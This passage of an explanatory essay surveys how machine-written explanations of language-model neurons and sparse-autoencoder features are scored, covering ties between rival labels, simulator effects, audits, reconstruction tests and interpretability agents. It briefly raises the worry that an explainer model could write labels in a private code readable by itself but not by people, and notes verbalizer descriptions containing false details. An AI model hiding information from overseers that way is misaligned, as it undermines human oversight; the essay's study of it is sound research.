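A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no such relation.

Labels for the imaginary rabbit neuron can be scored on the nine tokens of "A rabbit crossed the road." and "The hare slept", assuming the neuron's activations on "The" and "slept" are zero. A simulator given the label "mentions of rabbits" might predict 10 on "rabbit" and 0 on everything else, for a score of 0.72. Given "mentions of rabbits and hares", it would predict 10 on both animals, for a score of 0.99. The second score falls just short of 1 because the neuron's activations on the two words differ slightly and it activates weakly on "crossed".

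### What OpenAI found

Most of the scores were low. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sampled 400 of the neurons and found an average score of 0.160. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations reached 0.8, and took this to mean that, according to GPT-4, they accounted for most of what strongly activated the neuron. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 such explanations, or roughly one for every 180 neurons.

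Scores were lower in deeper layers, and the thousand highest-scoring neurons were mostly in early ones. Scores also fell steeply as the network under study got larger, possibly because its later layers are harder to explain. Explanations improved slowly as the explainer got larger, but GPT-4 still wrote worse ones than people did. Larger simulators were also better, though none matched a human simulator.

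Part of the problem was the choice of unit. In one experiment, the researchers started with a random direction in layer 10, had it explained, adjusted the direction so that its activations better matched the simulator's predictions, and repeated the process. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for that layer's neurons. So GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels for some units. But because the procedure also adjusts the unit to fit its explanation, it may find directions that are easy to describe in English but that the network makes little use of.

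### Why rivals tie

Fix a neuron, a set of test texts and a simulator. Let a be the list of actual activations on those texts and s(E) the list of predictions that the simulator makes from the explanation E. The score of E is then r(a, s(E)). Suppose that two explanations yield the same predictions, so that s(E₁) = s(E₂). Then:

r(a, s(E₁)) = r(a, s(E₂))

The proof is trivial, but it applies to more than correlation. Any formula that compares predictions with activations will give E₁ and E₂ the same score, because the explanation affects the score only through the predictions. The same holds for ablation scoring, which OpenAI also tried. This method takes more compute and replaces the real activations in the network with the predicted ones.

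On the nine tokens above, "mentions of animals with long ears" would presumably tie with "mentions of rabbits and hares" at 0.99. A sentence about a donkey would separate them. Finding a sentence that separates "mentions of rabbits" from "mentions of things made up of rabbit stages" is much harder, if the simulator applies both labels correctly, because every text that mentions one mentions the other.

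Correlation adds some ties because, as Chen explains, multiplying all the predictions by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the score. For example, "activates strongly on years" and "activates weakly on years" tie if the simulator predicts 10 on years for the first, 4 on years for the second, and 0 on everything else for both. Davidson's comparison fits these ties well, since converting centigrade to Fahrenheit is the same kind of rescaling. These ties matter only if the label is meant to describe how strong the activations are.

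Two explanations can also get the same score by coincidence, when each is wrong about a different token. This is less serious than a tie in which their predictions match on every tested token, because a researcher can look at the tokens where the predictions differ and test more texts like them.

Dissimilar labels can also get the same score. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that many common metrics gave the same scores after massive changes to the concept labels.

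#### The tie in Bayesian terms

Bayes' rule gives the odds between two explanations once the activations are known:

P(E₁|a) / P(E₂|a) = [P(a|E₁) / P(a|E₂)] × [P(E₁) / P(E₂)]

The last ratio is the prior odds, meaning how much more plausible E₁ was than E₂ before anyone looked at the activations. The ratio before it is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each explanation makes the observed activations. To calculate it, the researcher has to assume something about how activations scatter around predictions, such as that each activation is the prediction plus a random error of a certain typical size. If the predictions and this assumption are the same for both explanations, the two probabilities are equal and the likelihood ratio is 1.

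Someone who thought E₁ three times as likely as E₂ should therefore still think so after a tie, and also after a thousand more excerpts on which the predictions agree. Most people would choose "rabbits" over "rabbit stages" without hesitation, and they may well be right to, but the preference comes entirely from the prior. (What could justify such a prior is a separate problem.)

When the predictions differ, the score provides evidence. Suppose the activations are a rescaled copy of the predictions plus normally distributed errors, with the scale and the size of the errors fitted separately for each explanation. Then the explanation with the higher positive correlation also has the higher likelihood. Real activations don't meet these assumptions, so the score is at best a rough stand-in for a likelihood.

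In the terms of Quine's debate with Chomsky, a tie on 640 tokens establishes underdetermination and nothing stronger. The next excerpt may break it.

### The simulator's share of the score

A label yields predictions only when a simulator interprets it, so a low score may be due to the label or the simulator. This is an example of what philosophers of science call the Duhem–Quine problem. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of those assumptions is false.

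Changing the simulator can even reverse the ranking of two labels for the same neuron. Suppose a neuron has high activations on 2000, 2001, 2002 and 2003, and the labels are "years between 2000 and 2003" and "the years 2000, 2001 and 2002". A simulator that takes "between" to include both end years will get all four right from the first label and miss one from the second. A simulator that excludes the end years will miss two from the first label and still only one from the second, so the second label will score higher.

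A weak simulator can also give different scores to labels that predict the same activations. "The years 2000 to 2003" and the label about Clinton and Bush are such a pair, but a small model might fail to infer from the presidents' names that it should predict a high activation on "2002". The presidential label would then score lower for a reason unrelated to the neuron. A perfect simulator would make the same predictions from both labels. We should therefore expect better simulators to produce more ties of this kind, because they remove score differences that come only from how easy the labels are to read.

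Real simulators rarely give two labels exactly the same numbers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording by scoring paraphrases of the same explanations of sparse-autoencoder features. The intraclass correlation of the simulation scores, which is the share of their variation that comes from stable differences between units, was 0.86 in one language model and 0.93 in another. These values are good by the usual standards, but a small gap between two rivals could still easily come from phrasing.

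The score also depends on the simulator. Chen rescored the 400 GPT-2 neurons with the same explanations and excerpts but replaced GPT-4 with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average score rose from 0.160 to 0.197, but the change was uneven, with scores rising for 256 neurons and not for the other 144. Because each neuron had only one explanation, the comparison does not show that changing the simulator can reverse the ranking of rival explanations, but uneven changes are what one would expect if it could.

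Lee and colleagues selected neurons with published scores above 0.35, had GPT-4 explain them again using OpenAI's original prompt, and used a version of GPT-3.5 as the simulator. The new scores averaged only 0.23. The weaker simulator is probably one reason, but the explanations were also new, and neurons chosen for their high scores would tend to score lower the second time anyway.

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) argues that the explainer and simulator should be different models and that the simulator should be aligned with human readers. One worry is that a model might write labels in a private code that it can decode and people can't. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations that scored well.

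### What ten excerpts can reveal

Because the test mixes five top excerpts with five random ones, it is possible to get a respectable score without saying which words activate the neuron. Chen tried a rule that predicts 1 on every token of the top excerpts and 0 on every token of the others. It averaged 0.227 on the 400 neurons and beat GPT-4 on 287 of them. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which had not been told which excerpts were which, but it shows how much of the score can be obtained just by telling the two kinds of excerpt apart.

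Predictions that are constant within each excerpt can score at most η, where η² is the share of the variation in activations that lies between excerpts rather than within them. Predicting each excerpt's true average scores exactly η. For the 400 neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. A label like "articles about the 2000 election" could get a positive score just by identifying the right excerpts, even if the neuron responds only to the numeral. Chen recommends reporting the correlation within excerpts separately, since a label that only identifies the topic does not raise it.

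The scores still depend on the explanations. When Chen shuffled the explanations so that Jev read one for a different neuron, Jev's average score fell from 0.197 to 0.017.

#### "2000 and 2001"

Huang and colleagues showed that a label can be badly wrong and still get a perfect score. Their imaginary neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers does not activate the neuron. The five top excerpts all contain "2000", where the label is right, so the mistake will usually go unnoticed unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001".

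If p is the proportion of excerpts that contain "2001", the probability that at least one of five random excerpts does is:

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", this probability is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the explanations "2000" and "2000 and 2001" tie. A researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one "2001", since 0.999ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 3,000.

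This calculation leaves out the top excerpts, which could also expose the mistake. Texts that mention 2000 are probably more likely than most to mention 2001, so the true chance of catching the mistake may be well above 0.5%.

Even if a random excerpt exposed the wrong label's error, its score would fall only slightly. Suppose that each top excerpt contains "2000" once, that the neuron has the same activation each time, and that a single random excerpt contains "2001". The simulator makes one false prediction in 640 tokens, and the score drops from 1 to 0.91, still above the 0.8 that OpenAI treated as a good explanation. The correct label would score 1, so someone who compared the two scores could identify it, but someone who had only the wrong label would have no reason to look for a better one.

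Labels for real units can have the same fault. EleutherAI discusses a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it covers all the texts that activate the feature, and simulation scoring tends to raise the score for that coverage more than it lowers it for the excess. The earlier paper by Bills and colleagues credits Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that the explanations were overly broad.

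### An audit of the best explanations

Huang and colleagues then tested how accurate OpenAI's best explanations were. They drew 300 at random from those that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they used GPT-3.5, as described above, to build one set of sentences containing words that fit the label and another containing words that activated the neuron. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

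The neurons activated on 64% of the words that fitted their labels (the precision), and the labels covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons (the recall). The mean F1, a kind of average pulled toward the lower of the two, was 0.56. For example, a neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" activated on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, labelled "color-related words", activated on violet and pink but not on magenta.

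These are poor results for the top 0.6% of the explanations, though far better than chance. When the researchers paired explanations with neurons at random, F1 was zero. The correlation between F1 and the original simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score among these explanations did not indicate a more accurate label.

That may not hold for all of OpenAI's scores. The 300 explanations all scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to shrink when one variable covers such a narrow range. Labels that score 0.9 may well be more accurate on average than labels that score 0.1. The two measures also test different things. The simulation score reflects how strong the activations are in ordinary text, where red is much more common than magenta. The audit gives equal weight to every word on GPT-3.5's list and to every activation above zero, however weak. A label can therefore describe the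 strongest activations well and still fail the audit. But the activation claim, read strictly, is about all the texts the label covers, so the audit is the better test of it.

### Scoring practice in 2026

GPT-2 XL and GPT-4 are both far behind current AI models, so these numbers are best treated as historical, but later work has continued to use the method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied automatic explanation to millions of sparse-autoencoder features and proposed new ways to score the results. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) still used simulation, with GPT-4o used both to explain and to simulate, on four top-activating and four random excerpts.

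Van der Ben and colleagues use simulation as one of four metrics. In the other three, a model classifies texts or marked words instead of predicting activations. They found average simulation scores between 0.57 and 0.71 for features in a small language model, depending on the collection of texts. These scores are far higher than those of GPT-2's neurons, though the units, models and excerpts all differ.

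The averages hide how unreliable the simulation scores of individual features are. When the researchers drew a new random set of activating examples from the same texts, the intraclass correlation for simulation was about zero in both models they studied. A feature that scored well on one draw was no more likely than any other to score well on the next. The ten best features on each draw overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Two rival explanations of one feature would normally be scored on the same excerpts, which removes some of this noise, but a higher score on a single draw is still weak evidence that one explanation is better.

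The way examples are stored can also inflate scores. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, stores many examples as 17-token excerpts centred on the strongest activation. Chen found that a rule that ignores the explanation and predicts a high activation on the middle token and zero elsewhere scored 0.732 on average over 500 features. On 49 features for which Chen cut longer excerpts at random positions, rules that ignored the explanation scored close to zero, while Jev scored 0.331 with the right explanation and 0.013 with a shuffled one. A test can therefore be built so that the score depends mainly on what the explanation says. Chen recommends reporting the score of the best explanation-free rule next to every explanation's score.

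### Judging a description by reconstruction

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) describes a different kind of test, developed at Anthropic for its Claude models. The test applies to h, the list of all the activations in one layer for one token. One model, the verbalizer, turns h into a few paragraphs of English. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce h from the English alone. Chalnev independently arrived at a similar method in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*.

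If V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor, the error on h is the squared distance between h and R(V(h)). The score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activations every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers trained both models together to reduce the error and reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

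This test is more demanding in one way, because the description has to determine a long list of numbers instead of one number per token. Two unrelated descriptions are unlikely to lead to exactly the same list. But the description still affects the score only through the reconstruction, so by the earlier proof, two descriptions tie if R gives the same output for both.

Training the reconstructor along with the verbalizer creates a further kind of tie. Let π be any reversible code for texts, such as one that swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur. Define a new verbalizer V′ that writes what V would have written, but in code, and a new reconstructor R′ that decodes the text before doing what R would have done. Then for every h:

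R′(V′(h)) = R(π⁻¹(π(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The new pair has the same score as the old one, although its descriptions mention mice wherever the old ones mentioned rabbits. The changes to the writer and the reader cancel out, as the two changes do in Quine's proxy-function argument.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that nothing in the training objective requires the descriptions to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activations. The preference for "rabbit" over "mouse" comes mostly from the starting point. Before the main training, they trained both models on ordinary English summaries of texts, written by Claude, and during the main training they used a penalty that helps keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the summaries, the descriptions sometimes became garbled while the score went up. In Bayesian terms, the summaries work like a prior, and we cannot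 use the reconstruction score to check it.

With that starting point, the models seem to rely on the ordinary meanings of words. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, which would be surprising if the descriptions were written in a private code. On tests where the researchers knew what information the activations should contain, the descriptions also became more informative during training.

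Many of the details were nevertheless false. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were true. The researchers advise readers to trust the general themes more than the details, give more weight to claims that recur over neighbouring tokens, and check hypotheses by other methods.

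## Finding texts on which rival explanations disagree

A tie ends when someone finds a text on which the two explanations predict different activations. Sampling random excerpts is a slow way to find one. The labels "2000" and "2000 and 2001", for instance, would probably stay tied through several hundred excerpts. Working out how the explanations differ, then looking for a text on which that difference changes the predictions, is quicker.

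### Five kinds of difference

| Explanation | Rival | How they differ | A text that would separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | one is broader | "The bus stop was empty." |
| reasoning | words that often accompany reasoning, such as "therefore" | one is a correlated stand-in | a shopping list with "therefore" added |
| life on land | the word "terrestrial" | meaning against word form | "Badgers live in woods." |
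| song titles | song titles or dates | one names a single item of an "or" | a sentence that begins with a date |
| rabbits and hares | rabbits and hares, except in rhyming recipes | an exception nobody has tried | a rhyming recipe for rabbit stew |

A label for the "don't stop" unit can be too narrow as well as too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of "'stop' after 'don't'", which leaves out "won't stop". A researcher can test whether a label is too broad by writing texts that fit it and checking whether they all activate the unit. To show that a label is too narrow, the researcher needs texts that activate the unit but don't fit the label, and the label can't be used to find them.

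Units that seem to respond to something abstract are a particular worry, because they may instead respond to a simpler cue that often appears with it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that the training penalty that keeps most of an autoencoder's values at zero can favour simple, recurring cues over reasoning itself, which takes many forms. To test for this, they add cue words to texts and use a language model to look for counterexamples. If adding "therefore" to a shopping list activates a unit labelled "reasoning", the label is probably wrong.

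The "terrestrial" example comes from *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Neuronpedia's label for a unit in the language model GPT-OSS-20b mentioned land-based contexts such as habitats, animals or planets. When the researchers ran their own texts through the model, the unit responded to the word "terrestrial" and to fragments of it, such as "restrial". Ordinary excerpts would rarely show whether the unit responds to the word or the topic, because people mostly use the word when writing about life on land.

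Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real failures are labels that are too broad or too narrow. On their account, a label is too narrow if it names only one of several things that activate the neuron. It is too broad if it names a stand-in for what activates the neuron, because some texts contain the stand-in without activating the neuron. This simplification is useful, but a label that names a stand-in can be both too broad and too narrow. If a neuron responds to the copyright symbol and its label is "years between 2000 and 2003", the label covers news reports that don't activate the neuron and misses a copyright notice from 1987 that does.

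### Grue

The rhyming recipe is a mild version of a puzzle that Nelson Goodman published in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman calls a thing grue if it is examined before some chosen future date and is green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green", yet the two claims disagree about every emerald first examined after that date.

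Goodman argued that we can't rule out "grue" because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". He concluded that we can't tell from a hypothesis's form whether to extend it to new cases. He suggested that we prefer "green" because people have already used it in far more predictions, a quality he called entrenchment.

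It is easy to build a label of this kind for a neuron. Let T be the set of texts that someone has tested and E any label. Define a rival, E*, that covers the same texts as E inside T and, outside T, covers exactly the texts that E does not. Then E and E* tie on every score calculated from T and disagree about every other text there is. GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,257, so the number of possible full-length texts is

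50,257¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁴⁸¹⁴

and the tens of thousands of excerpts in OpenAI's study leave practically all of them outside T.

A neuron is a fixed function of text once training has ended, so a researcher can test it now on any text where E and E* disagree, whereas nobody can examine next year's emeralds today. If she runs one text from outside T and E predicts the activation correctly, E* is false. Someone could then add that text to T and define a new E*. No finite number of tests can prevent this, but a single run can refute each new version. There is already a fact about what the neuron does on texts that nobody has run. Rivals like E* therefore leave the activation claim underdetermined, but they give no reason to think it indeterminate.

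Most people would rightly dismiss E* without testing it. But trained networks do have odd exceptions, so explanations that include them are generally harder to dismiss. In Huang and colleagues' audit, one neuron activated on 1959 but not on 2003. The explanation "four-digit years, except some" would have sounded contrived until somebody tried 2003.

### Scores that ignore the difference

A text on which two labels disagree is useful only if the score reflects the disagreement. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary image-network neuron that activates on pets. The test set consists of pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. They compare three metrics. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that the label covers, and precision is the share of the covered pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union, which measures overlap, is the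 number of pictures that are both covered and activating divided by the number that are either.

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" have the same recall, although "animal" is wrong about half the pictures, and "pet", "dog" and "cat" all have the same precision. Only the overlap score puts "pet" alone at the top. But "dogs and cats" would tie with "pet" on all three metrics unless the pictures included another kind of pet, such as a hamster.

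Many published metrics have one of these two weaknesses. To find out which, the researchers took neurons with labels known to be good and recorded which inputs each label covered. They then damaged the record in two ways:

- In the missing-labels test, they removed each covered input from the record with a probability of one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow.
- In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the label covered about twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad.

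A reliable metric should give the damaged label a lower score. A metric passed if its score dropped noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each test, both for real neurons in vision and language models and for simulated neurons that matched their labels perfectly.

Only five of the 18 metrics passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the overlap score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall never dropped in the extra-labels test. Plain accuracy failed both tests because, when a neuron rarely activates, most inputs neither activate it nor fit the label, and these inputs dominate the score.

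It is easy to see why correlation passes. When a neuron and its label are both yes-or-no and both rare, their correlation is approximately:

r ≈ √(precision × recall)

A label should score about 0.71 instead of 1 if it covers only half the right inputs, or if it covers twice as many inputs as it should.

This works only if the test inputs are a fair sample. When the researchers drew half the inputs from the highest activations and half at random, as OpenAI had done, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Its score dropped for only 60% of the real neurons, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. A few random texts seldom include one that the label wrongly covers, as with "2000 and 2001". Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found that so many of OpenAI's highest-scoring labels were inaccurate.

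They also tested how well each metric distinguished correct from incorrect labels for neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. Correlation did best, averaging 0.88 out of 1, but fell to 0.66 with the mixture of top and random inputs.

Uniform sampling is inefficient for sparse-autoencoder features. According to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, a typical feature activates on fewer than one context in 10,000. A practical test therefore has to include extra activating texts. To catch labels that are too broad, it also needs a better source of non-activating texts than a small random sample.

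### Detection and fuzzing

The same paper, from EleutherAI, introduced two tests that take less compute and use a label to sort texts. In detection, a language model is given the label and several excerpts and picks out the ones that activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the unit. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) groups both tests with simulation, because in all three a model predicts the unit's behaviour from the label.

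In the paper's example, the label is "words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The detection model should choose a sentence about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. The fuzzing model should accept the first sentence when "tight end" is marked and reject a sentence about offensive line coaches if only "about" is marked.

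Detection and fuzzing are sensitive to different rival explanations. Suppose a unit activates on "tight end" and its two candidate labels are "sentences about American football" and "the words 'tight end'". Detection may not distinguish the labels, because a model can pick out the right excerpts from the topic alone. Fuzzing should distinguish them, because only the second label indicates which tokens should be marked. Conversely, a label that names a common word but omits the context in which the unit activates can score well in fuzzing and worse in detection. The paper recommends using both tests for this reason.

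Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation, so the researchers could use 100 activating and 100 non-activating excerpts for each unit. They took the activating ones evenly from the whole range of activation strengths. This showed that labels the explainer wrote from the strongest examples alone tended to be too narrow and missed weaker activations, while labels it wrote from the whole range were sometimes too broad to mean much. People's ratings of labels for 81 units had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

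Neither test is good at exposing a label that is slightly too broad. For example, a text about the months in *The Lord of the Rings* doesn't help decide between the labels "tight end" and "football positions", because neither label applies to it. EleutherAI had already acknowledged that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision, and found that its fuzzing model could not reliably reject excerpts with the wrong tokens marked.

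Chen found another problem with fuzzing. In Neuronpedia's stored tests for one autoencoder, wrongly marked excerpts had 3.6 marks on average, while correctly marked ones had 1.9. A rule that ignored the label and only counted marks had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models, although Chen had to tell the rule how many marks the wrong excerpts carried. When Chen rebuilt the excerpts so that the marks no longer revealed which ones were wrong, the rule fell to chance. A Llama model that had scored the original excerpts did almost exactly as well as before, so it had apparently not been relying on the number of marks. Chen does not claim that any published ranking is wrong.

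### One neuron in four collections of text

A researcher who tests rival labels on texts from a single collection may never find the texts that would tell the labels apart. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World". Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, they were statements that began with a date, such as one about an air battle on 15 September 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

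Anyone who had seen only the Quora questions would probably have written "questions about the meaning of songs", and a test on more Quora questions would have confirmed it. Other neurons also showed different patterns in different collections. Two people looked for patterns in the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. They agreed that there was a pattern for 20 of the neurons, but for only 14% of sets of ten random sentences. Across four collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

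The researchers found that BERT places sentences from the four collections in largely separate regions of its activation space, and that similar sentences lie close together within each region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will therefore resemble one another within a region, but differ in kind between regions. Random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, in 27 cases out of 33. This makes it less appealing to conclude that neuron 221 responds to songs, dates or things in pockets, since a label with those three items might predict the neuron's highest activations in three collections and fail in a fourth.

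A neuron's highest activations in one collection may not be high compared with those in another. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of pairs of collections. In the other pairs, the top ten sentences from one collection all activated the neuron less than any of the top ten from the other. A label for the weaker ten describes text that activates the neuron only moderately, and someone who compared activation values across collections would notice this.

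These results come from whole sentences and BERT's own neurons, so they may not carry over to sparse-autoencoder features, which activate much more rarely. Similar caution still applies to those features, because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders with random components scored 0.87 for interpretability, nearly as high as the 0.90 for fully trained ones. A clear pattern in a unit's top texts is good evidence about those texts, but weaker evidence that the network has a unit for the pattern.

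### One label for many units

A single label may also fit many units. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two language models. The features had only 235 distinct labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features across 18 layers and several parts of the two models.

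McCann measured how much the labels leave out. Picking one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits of information. If nₐ features have the label a, the average amount still missing after someone reads the label is:

Σₐ (nₐ / 722) · log₂ nₐ ≈ 2.85 bits

That is like choosing among about seven features. The calculation leaves out what a reader would know from the feature's layer and model, so the uncertainty is smaller in practice.

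Features can share a label without being mislabeled, and "plural nouns" may correctly describe what activates all 101 features with that label. But the people who wrote the labels also left notes, which describe some of these features as active in algebra, some as active in scientific writing, and some as predicting words like "are" and "were". For those features, "plural nouns" is probably too broad, or describes what activates the feature when it should describe what the feature predicts.

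To catch such labels, McCann proposes discrimination scoring, which compares a feature with its nearest neighbours:

1. Find the k other features whose activating texts overlap most with those of the feature f.
2. For each neighbour g, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, t⁺ activates f but not g, and t⁻ activates g but not f.
3. Have a language model read f's label and estimate, for each text, the probability J that f activates on it.
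4. Calculate the share of pairs in which J(t⁺) is greater than J(t⁻), and average it over the k neighbours.

A label that is equally true of f and g scores about 0.5, however well it predicts f on random texts. This is a good way to find close counterexamples, because they come from real text that the neighbours respond to and don't have to be invented. If "plural nouns" and "plural nouns in algebra" are rival labels for f, and one neighbour responds to plural nouns in news reports, the algebra label should score much higher.

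The method takes roughly 32 times as much compute as one detection score when it uses eight neighbours and four pairs for each. McCann has not yet run it or measured how often machine-written labels coincide, though he expects them to do so more often than human ones. Discrimination scoring also can't be used on two features that activate on exactly the same texts, since there are no pairs to compare. Features in successive layers might well be like this if the network passes the same information along. McCann also suggests dividing a label's detection score by the number of features that share it. This takes less compute but seems too harsh, because it would divide the score of "plural nouns" by 101 even for a feature that responds only to plural nouns.

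### Writing new texts

When no existing text separates two labels, E₁ and E₂, someone can write one. A good test text is one for which the labels make confident, opposite predictions. If the probability of an activation is 0.9 under E₁ and 0.1 under E₂, observing an activation multiplies the odds in favour of E₁ by nine. Activations on two such texts multiply the odds by 81 if the errors on the two texts are independent.

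#### Texts written from a label

The simplest approach is to have a language model write texts that fit a label and see whether they activate the unit. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called SASC that scores a label by taking the unit's average activation on texts written to fit the label and subtracting its average activation on unrelated texts, in standard deviations. In a test on artificial units with known answers, SASC's labels were right 88% of the time.

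Texts that a model writes from a label often reveal when the label is too broad. EleutherAI found that many labels led to sentences that did not activate the unit at all, possibly because the labels left out necessary context. But such texts rarely show that a label is too narrow. Given the label "'stop' after 'don't'", a model will write sentences with "don't stop", all of which activate the unit, and nobody will discover that "won't stop" activates it too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that scores based on generated inputs are biased toward specific labels for this reason. A label that is too broad can also go undetected if the model writes only the most typical cases.

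*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* searches for sentences that resemble the activating texts but do not activate the unit, and uses them as counterexamples to labels that are too broad. For the "don't stop" unit, "The bus will stop here" would be a much better counterexample than a random sentence about the weather.

#### Agents that run their own tests

An agent here is a language model that can choose its own inputs, see the activations and decide what to try next. In Han and colleagues' method, GPT-5 writes four explanations from the ten excerpts that most activate a unit, then writes a text to test each one. Depending on the result, it accepts the explanation, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries another text. Neuronpedia had labelled one unit in the language model Qwen3-4b as responding to contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't",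 neither of which activated the unit, and narrowed the label to "can't". The agent can also accept several explanations for one unit, so it is better suited to units that respond to one thing or another than methods that produce a single label.

The researchers tested 120 units from three language models. Texts written from the new labels activated the units far more reliably than texts written from Neuronpedia's. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, the score for this rose from 0.12 to 0.67. The labels' predictions on existing texts improved much less, and in one layer of Qwen3-4b they did not improve at all. We would expect this if some of the new labels were accurate but too narrow. Each text is also written to fit one explanation and may fit the rivals too.

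With real units, nobody can be certain that the agent found the right answer. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *FIND* by building more than 2,000 functions whose rules they knew. Some score a word from 0 to 1 for its association with a concept, or with either of two concepts. Others look up facts but have a planted exception, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. Rules with such exceptions closely resemble grue-like rules.

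An agent built on GPT-4 tried to identify a function designed to score words for their association with road transport. "Car" scored 0.98, "motorcycle" 0.95, and "airplane" and "boat" almost nothing. The agent concluded that the function responded to ground transportation vehicles. But it had also tried "train", which scored only 0.13, so it overlooked a result that distinguished the road transport rule from its own broader explanation.

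The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to begin with common words like "apple" and "dog", from which it could learn nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. When the researchers gave it a few examples to start from, its success rate on the concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. A model that saw the examples but ran no experiments also reached 89%. On the factual functions, experiments raised the rate from 74% to 92%. The agents still sometimes missed small exceptions, and the test for written descriptions was lenient, because a model only had to match each description to one of three inputs or input-output pairs. The failure rate is out of date, but FIND is still a good way to test whether an agent can find exceptions at all.

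Newer agents search more deliberately. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies larger parts of a network than single neurons, writes down three to five plausible hypotheses in every round before choosing its next experiments. This at least encourages it to consider rival explanations. By default, a model in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) writes 24 test texts, including positive, negative, borderline and adversarial ones, and the agent aims for 80% accuracy. If six of the 24 texts were adversarial, a label could fail four of those six and still reach that target, so accuracy in each category matters more than total accuracy.

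The agent in *From Input to Output* (2026) varies the template of a text and the words around a token to find which conditions the unit needs to activate. This should work well on stand-ins, because a researcher can keep the suspected cue and replace everything else, or replace the cue and keep the rest. MAIA, an earlier agent for image networks, could do something similar by editing pictures.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives agents the reverse task. An agent receives a concept, writes up to 64 texts at a time, and has to find the feature in an autoencoder that best fits the concept. To do well, it presumably has to distinguish the right feature from others that would share its label. The final test uses texts the agent has not seen, so it can't succeed just by choosing a feature that fits its own examples.

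### Rivals that no text separates

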